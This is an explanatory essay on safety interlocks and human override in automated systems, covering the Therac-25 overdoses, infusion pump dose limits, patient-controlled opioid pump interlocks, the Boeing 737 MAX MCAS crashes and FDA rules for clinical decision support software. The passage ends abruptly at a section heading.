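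AECL did not duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25, because the computer could control and monitor the equipment. The machine still cut the power after some hardware faults. But the software now positioned the turntable, checked its position and turned on the beam, so a programming error could create a danger and defeat the check for it. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It gave a probability of 1 in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the number.

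### An edit made within eight seconds

On March 21, 1986, an operator at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the patient's prescription called for electrons. It was an easy slip, since most of her patients had X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to an "e", pressed the return key through the remaining fields and saw the message "beam ready". The software had done the following:

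1. One routine read the original "x", chose the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds.
2. The routine should have watched for edits throughout those eight seconds. Because of a programming mistake, it stopped watching after the first part of the delay and missed her correction.
3. Another routine read the corrected "e" and moved the turntable to the electron position.
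4. No part of the software compared the beam settings with the turntable position.

When the operator turned on the beam, her screen showed the corrected prescription, but the machine fired with X-ray settings while the turntable was in place for electrons. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in less than a second, compared with the prescribed 180. The patient died of complications five months later. The same sequence caused a fatal overdose of another patient at the center on April 11.

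The fault appeared only when someone typed quickly, so experienced operators were more likely to trigger it. Fritz Hager, the center's physicist, worked with the operator to reproduce it and needed practice to type fast enough. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them about the speed. The company then told hospitals to pull the cap off the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts. That blocked one way to trigger the fault but left other errors in the software.

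One of those errors injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software had its own interlock to keep the beam off while the turntable was in a position used only for aiming, with a mirror where the target should be. The software ran this check only when a counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter could not go above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes, and the interlock failed open. The patient should have received 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. Hundreds of ordinary tests could easily have missed the error.

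### Pressing "P" after Malfunction 54

At Tyler, the machine stopped almost immediately after the first overdose and displayed "Malfunction 54". The manual did not explain the code, and a sheet on the machine listed it only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units requested, but this reading was low because the beam had been too intense for the dose sensors.

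The machine classified the problem as a "treatment pause", so the operator could resume with the same settings by pressing "P" for "proceed". She did, as she normally would after a pause. The patient was getting up from the table to find help when the second burst hit him. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

A pause was a soft stop, because operators could press "P" to proceed up to five times before the machine went into a "treatment suspend", which required a full reset. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, where the operator had pressed "P" repeatedly while the display read "no dose", Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions trigger a suspend. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. A suspend might have spared the first patient at Tyler the second burst,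 but it would have come too late to prevent the initial burst.

The Tyler operator's decision resembles that of a doctor who overrides a drug alert after hundreds of useless ones. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator had also learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. But a doctor can at least read in the alert what the danger is. The information in front of the operator suggested that the patient had received too little radiation, so she had no good reason to refuse to continue.

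### The same bug on the Therac-20

The Therac-20 contained the same editing error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his center's machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever new students began using it, then went months without doing so. The students made many mistakes at the keyboard and corrected them in unusual ways. When their edits triggered the bug, separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Nobody was hurt, and the center had tolerated the blown fuses since it acquired the machine.

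A safeguard must not depend on the software it guards. It needs its own way to measure the danger and stop the machine, or one error can disable both the software and the safeguard. Leveson and Turner conclude that manufacturers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They also warn against blaming the accidents on a single cause. For instance, AECL had no proper procedure for following up reports of injuries, and it told the staff at Tyler that it knew of no earlier overdoses.

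AECL's final corrections, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 1987, included independent hardware. The old software had waited for three consecutive high readings before shutting off the beam, which took 0.3 seconds. A new circuit shut it off after a single high pulse, without relying on the software. Another device independently measured the turntable's position. An independent consultant had recommended such a device after the Hamilton accident, six months before the first overdose at Tyler. It probably would not have prevented the Tyler overdoses, because the turntable was where the corrected prescription required it to be. The single-pulse circuit measured the beam itself and would have limited the dose even though nobody understood the bug.

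Another consultant later inspected the code that controlled beam sweeping and energy selection. He found no faulty path, but the code was too complex for him to be confident, so AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions. Anderson had addressed this problem in 1972 by requiring that a checking mechanism be small enough to test completely. A simple circuit that trips above a fixed level can meet that requirement, but it would not detect a wrong prescription below that level.

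### Soft and hard limits in infusion pumps

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse enters. "Smart" pumps, which 89.5% of US hospitals reported using in 2018, compare the entry with a drug library, the hospital's list of drugs, concentrations and dose limits. According to *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, a nurse can confirm a dose beyond a soft limit and continue. If the dose is beyond a hard limit, the nurse has to change the entry or exit the dose-checking software.

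An invented drug has a usual rate of 2 milligrams an hour, a soft maximum of 5 and a hard maximum of 10. If the nurse misses the decimal point in 2.0 and enters 20, the pump will not start. If she enters 6, the pump warns her, but she can confirm the rate. If she enters 4 by mistake, the patient gets twice the intended dose without any warning, because 4 is below the soft maximum and acceptable for some other patient.

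*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* examined how staff responded to pump limits in a newborn unit from 2014 to 2016. Staff exceeded a soft maximum 10,168 times. They overrode the warning 8,075 times (79%), cancelled the entry 1,724 times and reprogrammed the dose 369 times. As with drug alerts, an override is not necessarily an error.

| Response to an entry above the maximum | Soft limit | Hard limit |
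|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 8,075 | 0 |
| Cancelled | 1,724 | 160 |
| Reprogrammed | 369 | 0 |

All 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum ended in cancellation because the pump allowed no other outcome. The researchers reviewed 20 of them by hand and judged that 15 were true discrepancies. The other five may have been staff running the pump fast to fill the tubing before connecting it, which the block only delayed. Some entries were up to 29 times the maximum. The sample is small, but it suggests that the hard limits mostly stopped gross errors.

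There is less evidence on what changes when a hospital adds hard limits. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (2017) compared 19,377 pump entries before five hospitals introduced upper hard limits for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, with 46,303 entries afterwards. The alert rate fell, which could mean that nurses made fewer mistakes. But the alert rate doesn't measure injuries, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes at the hospitals as the cause.

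Hard limits also work only when the nurse uses the drug library. Pumps usually have a basic mode in which the nurse enters a rate without choosing a drug, so the pump has no dose limit to apply. *Sentinel Event Alert 63*, a safety notice from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, gives the example of a busy health worker who enters a wrong flow rate outside the library and seriously injures a patient.

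*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana et al., 2026) reports 5,589 hard-limit blocks involving high-risk drugs at a Colombian university hospital. Staff complied with the pumps' drug library only 66% of the time in the first year. PSNet's *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (2024) summarizes a project at a children's hospital where use of the dose-checking software started at 46%. Updating the drug library reduced alerts and raised use more than any other step, presumably because nurses have less reason to avoid a library whose limits fit their patients.

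A hospital probably can't remove the basic mode, because nurses sometimes need a drug that the library lacks. It could have the pump enforce a single maximum flow rate in that mode, or require a second nurse to confirm the entry. Either would keep a check on the mode that people use to avoid the other limits.

### An interlock for patient-controlled opioid pumps

After surgery, many patients control part of their own pain relief through patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), in which a pump delivers a set dose of an opioid, such as morphine, when the patient presses a button. Opioids slow breathing, and too high a dose can stop it. The need to press the button seems to be a natural safeguard, because a very drowsy patient stops pressing it.

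Patients have still suffered overdoses. *Improving the Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusions with Safety Interlocks* (Cortès, Krishnan and colleagues, 2007) lists pump programming errors among the main causes of adverse events. If a nurse enters a morphine concentration of 1 milligram per milliliter when the actual concentration is 5, the patient receives 5 milligrams for each 1-milligram dose the pump calculates. A dose limit in the drug library would not catch this error, because the pump compares the limit with the calculated dose.

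Fazio and Firestone's *Fatal Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA) Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression* discusses a patient on a PCA pump who was awake and taking part in care until 2:45 a.m. At 4:05 a.m. staff found the patient unresponsive, and tests the next day confirmed brain death. Even an attentive nurse cannot watch every patient continuously for 80 minutes.

Cortès and his colleagues, who included the engineer Insup Lee and the anesthesiologist Julian Goldman, proposed connecting the pump to monitors that could stop it. *Physiological Control Systems*, from the University of Pennsylvania's mLab, describes one version in which a pulse oximeter, a sensor usually clipped to a finger, measures the patient's heart rate and blood oxygen level. A supervisor program reads the measurements and sends the pump a stop signal when they suggest breathing is failing.

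This interlock can catch the wrong concentration because it measures the patient instead of the pump's settings. King, Arney and colleagues (2010) built a prototype that linked several devices, and Feng, King and colleagues (2014) worked out a safety argument (a structured case for believing that a system is safe) for a similar system. Both were engineering studies, so they could not show how many overdoses the interlock would prevent on a ward.

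### A stop command or a permission that expires

In the mLab design, the pump keeps delivering the opioid unless the supervisor stops it. If the network loses the stop signal, the patient keeps receiving the drug, just as a pharmacy keeps filling a prescription if it never receives the cancellation.

Engineers can reverse this by giving the pump permission to run for only a short time. While the patient's readings are safe, the supervisor keeps renewing the permission. If a renewal does not arrive, the permission expires and the pump stops on its own. The corrected Therac-25 had a mechanical version of this, a foot switch that the operator had to hold down to keep certain parts moving.

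The timeline below shows an invented case in which the network fails at 2 a.m. and the patient's breathing starts to fail four minutes later. Each permission lasts one minute.

| Time | Event | Pump with a stop command | Pump with one-minute permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:59:45 | Readings are normal | Runs | Runs; permission lasts until 2:00:45 |
| 2:00:00 | Network fails | Runs | Runs on its last permission |
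| 2:00:45 | No renewal arrives | Runs | Stops and sounds an alarm |
| 2:04:00 | Oxygen level falls; supervisor sends a stop signal, which the network loses | Runs | Has been off for more than three minutes |
| 2:10:00 | Network recovers; supervisor sends the signal again | Stops | Stays off |

The pump that relies on a stop command keeps delivering the opioid for six minutes after the supervisor first tries to stop it. A pump with time-limited permission runs for at most one minute after the last renewal, even if the network fails. It must time that minute with its own clock and stop itself, because a network failure could block any message telling it to stop.

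The pump's settings determine how much drug the patient can receive in that minute. A continuous infusion of 2 milligrams an hour would deliver only about 0.03 milligrams. But if the patient presses the button, the pump might deliver a full 1-milligram dose before the permission expires. A designer could require a new permission for each button press and keep the general permission for the continuous infusion.

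The permission should also expire a fixed time after the measurement that justified it. Otherwise, a message that the network delays for five minutes could restart the pump based on old readings. The supervisor must not renew the permission when the finger clip has fallen off and there are no readings. If it treats missing data as normal, the system fails open even though the network is working.

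### False stops and untreated pain

If the patient in the timeline had been breathing normally throughout, the stop command would have been the better design, because the pump would have kept treating the patient's pain through the ten-minute network failure. A pump with time-limited permission would have stopped for no medical reason. A stop of a few minutes may matter little, but if nobody answers the alarm for two hours, a patient who has just had surgery could wake in severe pain and get no medication when they press the button.

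False stops could easily outnumber true ones because most patients are breathing well at any given time. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 patients use these pumps overnight and ten develop dangerously slow breathing. An interlock that catches nine of the ten, but wrongly stops the pump for 5% of the other 990, would produce nine true stops and about 50 false ones. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* mentions a clinician who was considering this kind of automatic stop and planned to track its unintended consequences. A trial should count hours without pain relief as well as breathing emergencies, because counting only the emergencies would overstate the interlock's benefit.

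The interlock can also miss real emergencies. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2006) notes that a pulse oximeter is less sensitive to failing breathing when the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Blood oxygen can then stay high for some time while the patient breathes too little. Adding a monitor that measures carbon dioxide in the breath could help, but if the pump runs only when both sensors give good readings, a fault in either one will stop it. Hospitals would have to accept more false stops to miss fewer emergencies.

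A nurse who has restarted the pump a dozen times because of a loose finger clip may restart it out of habit, much as the Therac-25 operator pressed the "P" key. The pump should therefore show why it stopped. If the message is "No signal from finger sensor", she should check the clip, but if it is "oxygen 82% for 30 seconds", she should check the patient's breathing before restarting the pump. After a stop for low oxygen, the pump should stay off until someone has examined the patient, because the opioid already in the blood keeps acting and the patient may need urgent treatment.

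Whether a false stop or a missed emergency does more harm depends on the drug. For a PCA opioid, a short false stop usually does less harm, so time-limited permission with a loud alarm is probably the better choice. Stopping a vasopressor could let a critically ill patient's blood pressure collapse within minutes.

### Devices that adjust treatment themselves

An automated insulin delivery system reads a patient's blood sugar and changes the insulin dose without waiting for approval. If it changes the dose every five minutes, asking for approval each time would mean 288 requests a day, some of them overnight. The user therefore rejects its decisions by interrupting the automation, and the device's own limits have to prevent unsafe doses the rest of the time.

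FDA calls these physiologic closed-loop controlled devices. A sensor measures something in the body, an algorithm calculates a response, and a pump or other machine delivers it. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) also covers machines that adjust anesthesia, oxygen, blood pressure or body temperature. Manufacturers can follow its recommendations or use another approach that satisfies the law. FDA added examples of devices and risks to the final version at manufacturers' request (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*).

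The main regulatory change since then is an FDA rule that brought ISO 13485, the international standard for manufacturers' quality systems, into US law on February 2, 2026. FDA considers the rule's requirements substantially similar to the old ones and has put a notice on the guidance encouraging manufacturers to review the rule. The guidance still cites the old provisions on design controls, and its recommendations on stopping and limiting treatment date from 2023.

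**Fallback modes.** The guidance recommends that devices detect unsafe conditions and switch to a fallback mode, a planned way of operating after a fault. This mode need not stop the device entirely. In one of FDA's examples, a sensor disconnects while a device is delivering a drug, and the device alerts the user and continues at a predetermined level without adjusting the dose. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, a 2026 study of a system tested on computer, bench and animal models, also suggests that a faulty system could return to a fixed infusion rate within set limits and sound loud alarms.

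For insulin, a preset background rate might be a reasonable fallback. But if the last reading before the sensor failed showed blood sugar falling quickly, continuing at that rate could make it fall further. The manufacturer has to decide what the device should do in each case and how long it can safely run without new readings. FDA also recommends that designers consider how quickly the user can respond and whether the user has the training and access to reprogram the device. An alarm is a weak safeguard if the treatment becomes dangerous before a sleeping patient wakes up.

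FDA suggests limits on how much a device delivers, how quickly that amount changes and the total delivered over time, including any drug to which the body has not yet responded. The limit on the total matters for insulin, which takes time to work. In a hypothetical case, a device can give at most 2 units at once. The patient's blood sugar is high, so the device gives 2 units, then 2 more after each of the next two readings because the blood sugar has barely moved. Every dose is within the limit, but the patient now has 6 units beginning to act together. A separate limit of 4 units on recent insulin would have blocked the third dose.

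Some limits have to prevent the device from giving too little. FDA's example is an anesthesia machine, which should never deliver gas with less than 21% oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air.

FDA recommends that a device in fallback mode not impede a user who needs to take over treatment safely. Manufacturers should also describe which settings users can change and within what range. A user who takes over can prevent the next dose but cannot remove insulin the device has already delivered.

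Users also have to notice that something is wrong. The guidance warns that people who rely on automation may pay less attention and gradually lose the skill to do the task themselves. The device can also hide a problem by treating its effects. If a patient is bleeding internally, a machine that controls blood pressure may keep raising the vasopressor dose, so the pressure stays normal and the usual alarm never sounds. FDA therefore recommends showing how much drug the device has delivered and warning the user when, for example, it has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its target.

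Returning to automatic control also carries a risk. Suppose the insulin system's sensor fails and the patient injects 3 units with a pen. When the sensor recovers, the system has no record of that injection, so it may give a full dose as well. FDA recommends that, before resuming automatic control, the device prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that its limits account for it. This safeguard depends on the patient remembering the injection and entering it correctly.

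## The Boeing 737 MAX and a correction that did not last

Like an automated insulin system, a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX made adjustments without human approval. Pilots could stop it with a switch, but it could start again about five seconds after they released the switch. It restarted this way on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

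### What MCAS was for

The program was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down. Pilots call the stabilizer's setting "trim". When the trim is wrong, they have to pull or push on the control column to hold the nose in place, and they need more force the further off the trim is.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they were likely to affect how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. US rules do not allow the control column to become easier to pull as a stall approaches, and MCAS kept the required force high enough. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) adds in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that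 MCAS made the MAX so similar to the previous model that pilots did not need simulator training to switch. MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand and had fully retracted the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight.

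Boeing did not have to use both sensors because it had rated an unwanted activation as "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". In the simulator tests behind this rating, the stabilizer moved by 0.6 degrees, the MCAS limit at high speed. Boeing did not test the low-speed limit of 2.5 degrees. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed pilots would fully undo each movement before the next.

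### Ways to stop the nose-down trim

| What the pilots did | Effect on MCAS | When it could move the stabilizer again |
|---|---|---|
| Pulled back on the column | None | It never stopped |
| Pressed the electric trim switch | Stopped or reversed the movement | About five seconds after release, if the reading was still high |
| Extended the flaps | Took away a condition it needed | When the flaps were fully retracted |
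| Moved a cutout switch | Cut the power to the trim motor | When the pilots restored the power |

Pilots naturally pull back on the control column when the nose falls. On earlier 737s, this also stopped the motor from trimming the nose down, because the system blocked stabilizer movement that opposed the column. MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active.

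The trim switch on the control wheel interrupted MCAS but also reset it. If the pilots did not press the switch, MCAS would move the stabilizer once and then wait for the angle of attack to fall. Pressing the switch ended that wait and started a five-second delay, after which MCAS checked the angle again. The designers assumed that a pilot who used the switch would restore the correct trim, so a high angle five seconds later would need a new response. But if the sensor was stuck at a high reading, MCAS would respond again to the same false reading the pilot had just rejected.

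KNKT notes that a crew could therefore have stopped the repetition by not using the trim switch. That is hard to expect of pilots who don't know about MCAS and whose plane's nose is dropping.

Moving either of the cutout switches, which were next to each other behind the thrust levers, instead removed electrical power from the trim motor. MCAS could still send commands, but they would not move the stabilizer. The pilots' own electric trim stopped working too, so to adjust the stabilizer they had to turn a large wheel beside their seats by hand.

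### Lion Air 610

An engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft on October 28, 2018. The new sensor read 21 degrees too high. On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the aircraft repeatedly trimmed its nose down after the first officer released his trim switch. The captain took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognize this as a "runaway stabilizer", a fault for which pilots memorize a procedure. He then used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he turned it back on a few minutes later, the nose-down trim returned almost immediately. He turned it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

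After landing, the crew returned the cutout switches to normal. The captain reported disagreements in the airspeed and altitude displays and a warning light, but did not report that the crew had used the switches. An engineer flushed the air lines that feed those displays, tested them and released the aircraft with the bad sensor still in place.

Flight 610 took off the next morning with the same aircraft and a different crew. As the nose lifted, the left control column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall, and the displays disagreed again. When the flaps retracted, the stabilizer moved nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain pulled on the column within two seconds, but this had no effect on the movement. The captain then asked for the flaps to be extended. The crew retracted them again nearly three minutes later. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the flap position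 at that point, so the pilots may not have noticed that it mattered.

KNKT's log lists 26 activations in the remaining six and a half minutes, after at least one earlier activation. The captain countered 21 of them with the trim switch and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning that he had been trimming the nose up every few seconds.

The first officer used the switch too, but too briefly. On the trim scale, lower numbers mean more nose-down trim and 0 is the limit. The setting was 5.4 when MCAS next activated:

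| Time (UTC) | Movement | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | MCAS, 8 seconds down | 3.4 |
| 23:31:08 | First officer, 1 second up | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, 3 seconds down; first officer, 1 second up | 2.9 |
| 23:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds up | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds down | 1.3 |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds up | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds down | 0.3 |

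He rejected each movement, but the stabilizer never returned to its earlier position. With the flaps retracted, the pilots' switch also moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did, so undoing eight seconds of MCAS movement took more than eight seconds of pressing the switch. The pull on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, which was not enough to hold the nose up. The aircraft hit the sea, and all 189 people on board died.

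Nobody used the cutout because neither pilot identified the problem as a runaway stabilizer. The manuals and training did not mention MCAS. The first officer spent much of the flight looking for and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, while an air traffic controller kept giving the crew new headings. The captain's use of the trim switch may also have hidden the fault, since each press appeared to fix it for a few seconds.

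### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The crew of flight 302 used the cutout 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's accident investigators (EAIB), describes the sequence. Shortly after takeoff on March 10, 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor showed about 15. When the flaps retracted, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the trim from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain pressed his trim switch for about two seconds, raising the trim to 2.3, and MCAS activated again five seconds after he let go. He interrupted it and trimmed up for nine seconds, but this only brought the trim back to 2.3.

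The first officer twice suggested the cutout, and the captain agreed. Five seconds after the captain's last trim input, MCAS sent a third command, but the stabilizer did not move because the motor had no power.

Cutting the power had also left the stabilizer at 2.3 units, about half the setting before MCAS activated. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The engines stayed near takeoff thrust, and the speed rose past the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. The first officer tried to trim manually and reported within about ten seconds that it was not working. A likely explanation is that air pressing on a badly trimmed stabilizer at high speed can make the trim wheel very hard to turn.

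The captain then said "put them up", and the cockpit recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches. The motor had power again. The crew made two short nose-up inputs. About five seconds later, MCAS activated for the fourth and last time and moved the trim from 2.3 to 1.0. The nose dropped, and the recordings ended 23 seconds after that activation began. All 157 people on board died.

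Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. According to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, the Ethiopian report lists only MCAS activation as the probable cause. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* says the US National Transportation Safety Board proposed adding the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and management of thrust. NTSB (2022) published its comments separately because the Ethiopian report had left them out. NTSB also concluded that the sensor failed after being hit, most likely by a bird, and noted that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash.

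The American point about trim has some merit. If the captain had held the trim switch longer before the crew cut power to the motor, the stabilizer would have stopped closer to the right position. But he would have had well under a minute to work out that the order mattered, with the column shaking and ground warnings sounding, so even a crew that quickly chose the right switch could not rely on it.

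### Three changes to MCAS

Aviation authorities grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. During the grounding, Boeing announced that MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, activate only once in response to a false reading, and never move the stabilizer further than the pilots could counter with the column.

Comparing the sensors prevents most false activations, so the pilots have nothing to reject. The readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by up to 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so a comparison would probably have kept MCAS off on both flights. When the sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which is right, so MCAS does nothing. The comparison does not help if both sensors are wrong in the same way.

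Limiting MCAS to one activation per event makes the pilot's rejection last. The captain of flight 610 had to reject essentially the same command more than 20 times, but with the new software he would have had to correct the trim only once. Designers still have to define when one event ends and another begins. If MCAS becomes available again only after the angle of attack has returned to normal, a sensor stuck at 74 degrees cannot trigger it twice. A sensor that flickers between normal and high readings might still trigger it again, unless the software also requires the reading to stay normal for some time.

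Limiting how far MCAS can move the stabilizer protects the aircraft even if the pilots' rejection does not last, because they can still raise the nose with the column. The limit has to cover the total movement across all activations. The old software limited each activation separately, so MCAS could move the stabilizer again from wherever the previous activation and the pilots' correction had left it.

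### When a rejection should end

The original MCAS let a pilot's rejection expire after five seconds, even though nothing about the aircraft or the sensor had changed. Time alone is a poor reason to repeat a rejected action. If a doctor refuses an insulin dose, a program should need a new measurement from a working sensor before it proposes the same dose again, even an hour later.

A permanent rejection can also be dangerous. If one press of the trim switch had disabled MCAS for the rest of the flight, a pilot who corrected a harmless movement after takeoff would have been without it in a real near-stall an hour later. For MCAS this risk is probably small, since Boeing's revised version already stays off when the sensors disagree. The risk would be much greater for a function that warns of a stall or prevents one.

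The cutout had a more immediate drawback because it disabled too much. The autopilot could not engage while the switches were in the cutout position, so the crew of the evening flight to Jakarta flew by hand for about an hour and a half. The Ethiopian crew probably restored the power because they needed the electric trim, but this also let MCAS run the motor again. A switch that disabled only MCAS would have let them keep it off while they used the motor to raise the nose.

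Someone also has to decide whether a rejection stays in effect after the flight. Leaving the switches in cutout at Jakarta would have kept MCAS from moving the stabilizer the next morning, but it would have left the next crew without electric trim. Recording the cutout and grounding the aircraft until an engineer had found the cause would have been safer.

The aircraft had the data to show that its sensors disagreed, and Boeing had intended every MAX to display a message when this happened. In 2017, Boeing discovered that the software showed the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing decided that the missing message was not a safety problem and scheduled a fix for 2020. Lion Air had not bought the indicator. KNKT concluded that the captain would most likely have reported the message if he had seen it, and the repair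 procedure for that message would have led the engineer to check the sensor.

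## How medical software law treats a clinician who says no

US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if a doctor can check the reasons for a recommendation and decide for herself. The exemption relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes, much as Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS relied on pilots to correct that system's. It doesn't address what happens after a doctor rejects a recommendation. EU law goes further by requiring that people be able to override some AI systems, and for one use outside medicine it forbids any action until two people have confirmed the result.

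### Four conditions for the US exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some medical software from the legal definition of a device, and so from FDA's oversight of devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption for decision support. FDA issued this guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), and reissued it on January 29. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the reissued text.

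Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
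4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Under the condition on images and signals, an AI program that looks for nodules on scans is a device, even if a radiologist can easily reject its findings. Whether a program meets the condition can also depend on how often the patient is measured. FDA treats a single blood-sugar result as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. An insulin program that uses a few separate blood tests may qualify for the exemption, but the same program does not qualify if it is connected to a continuous monitor. FDA acknowledges a continuum between single results and patterns.

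FDA recommends that, to meet the independent-review condition, the software or its labeling identify the intended patients and the data used, and describe in plain language how developers built and tested the program. The output should also show anything unusual or missing for the particular patient. If a program recommends 28 units of insulin, for example, the doctor should be able to see that it had no record of whether the patient ate dinner. If the developers never tested it on people with kidney failure, who clear insulin slowly, she should be able to learn that before approving the dose for such a patient.

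Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA kept most of these recommendations from 2022 but now puts much more emphasis on usability. The explanation should present the most important information first and make further detail available, so that it doesn't overload the reader. This is sensible given how doctors respond to drug alerts. A ten-page description of an algorithm would allow independent review in theory, but few doctors would read it before an evening injection.

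The condition concerns what the software is intended to do. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that their software meets it, but a program doesn't automatically lose the exemption because busy doctors accept its advice without reading the explanation. An exempt program could therefore have a rejection rate near zero because its advice is excellent or because nobody checks it.

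### What FDA changed in January 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption, because FDA did not consider one specific output to be a "recommendation". FDA still reads the law that way, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, so FDA could decide to enforce the requirements without a new law.

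FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of programs that differ in one respect:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA continues to regulate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart and blood-vessel problems | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
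| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and treatment history | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Type of data |
| Summarizes a radiologist's own findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also finds abnormalities in the image itself | Type of data |

FDA does not explain how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one, according to an article in the National Law Review. This matters for the insulin program because a doctor who thinks 28 units is reasonable might think the same of 26 or 30, so a single number may not qualify. The program could show a range instead, but then the doctor has to choose the dose herself, which is some of the work the program was supposed to save.

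The policy also limits when a doctor can reasonably refuse a recommendation. If the software recommends the only appropriate treatment, any other choice is inappropriate by definition. Her refusal makes sense only if the software has misclassified the patient, for instance because it has no record of a recent bleed. She is therefore most useful for checking that classification, and the explanation on the screen should help her do so.

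In 2022, FDA excluded software for time-critical decisions from the device exemption for clinical decision support because it believed such software did more than support a professional. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* describes the new guidance as more flexible, since FDA removed most of that language and made urgency a factor in whether a professional can independently review the recommendation.

The change is smaller than it sounds. In the January 29 text, FDA still says that software for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet the independent-review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time. Software must meet all four conditions to be exempt, so failing this one makes it a device. What counts as urgent is still flexible, and FDA's examples do not set a cut-off in hours. Three hours is plenty of time to check a routine insulin dose, but a warning of heart trouble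 within 24 hours is too urgent for the exemption.

FDA also considers how automated the software is when deciding whether a professional can independently review a recommendation. In 2022, it discussed automation and urgency as part of deciding whether the software gave a recommendation at all. Automation fits better under independent review, because the worry is that people stop checking the software's recommendations.

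The guidance describes two kinds of error from automation bias. A doctor may follow bad advice, or she may fail to act because the software did not prompt her. The ability to reject a recommendation helps only with the first kind. If the insulin program misses a dangerous fall in blood sugar and displays nothing, there is no recommendation for her to reject.

### Software that acts without a clinician

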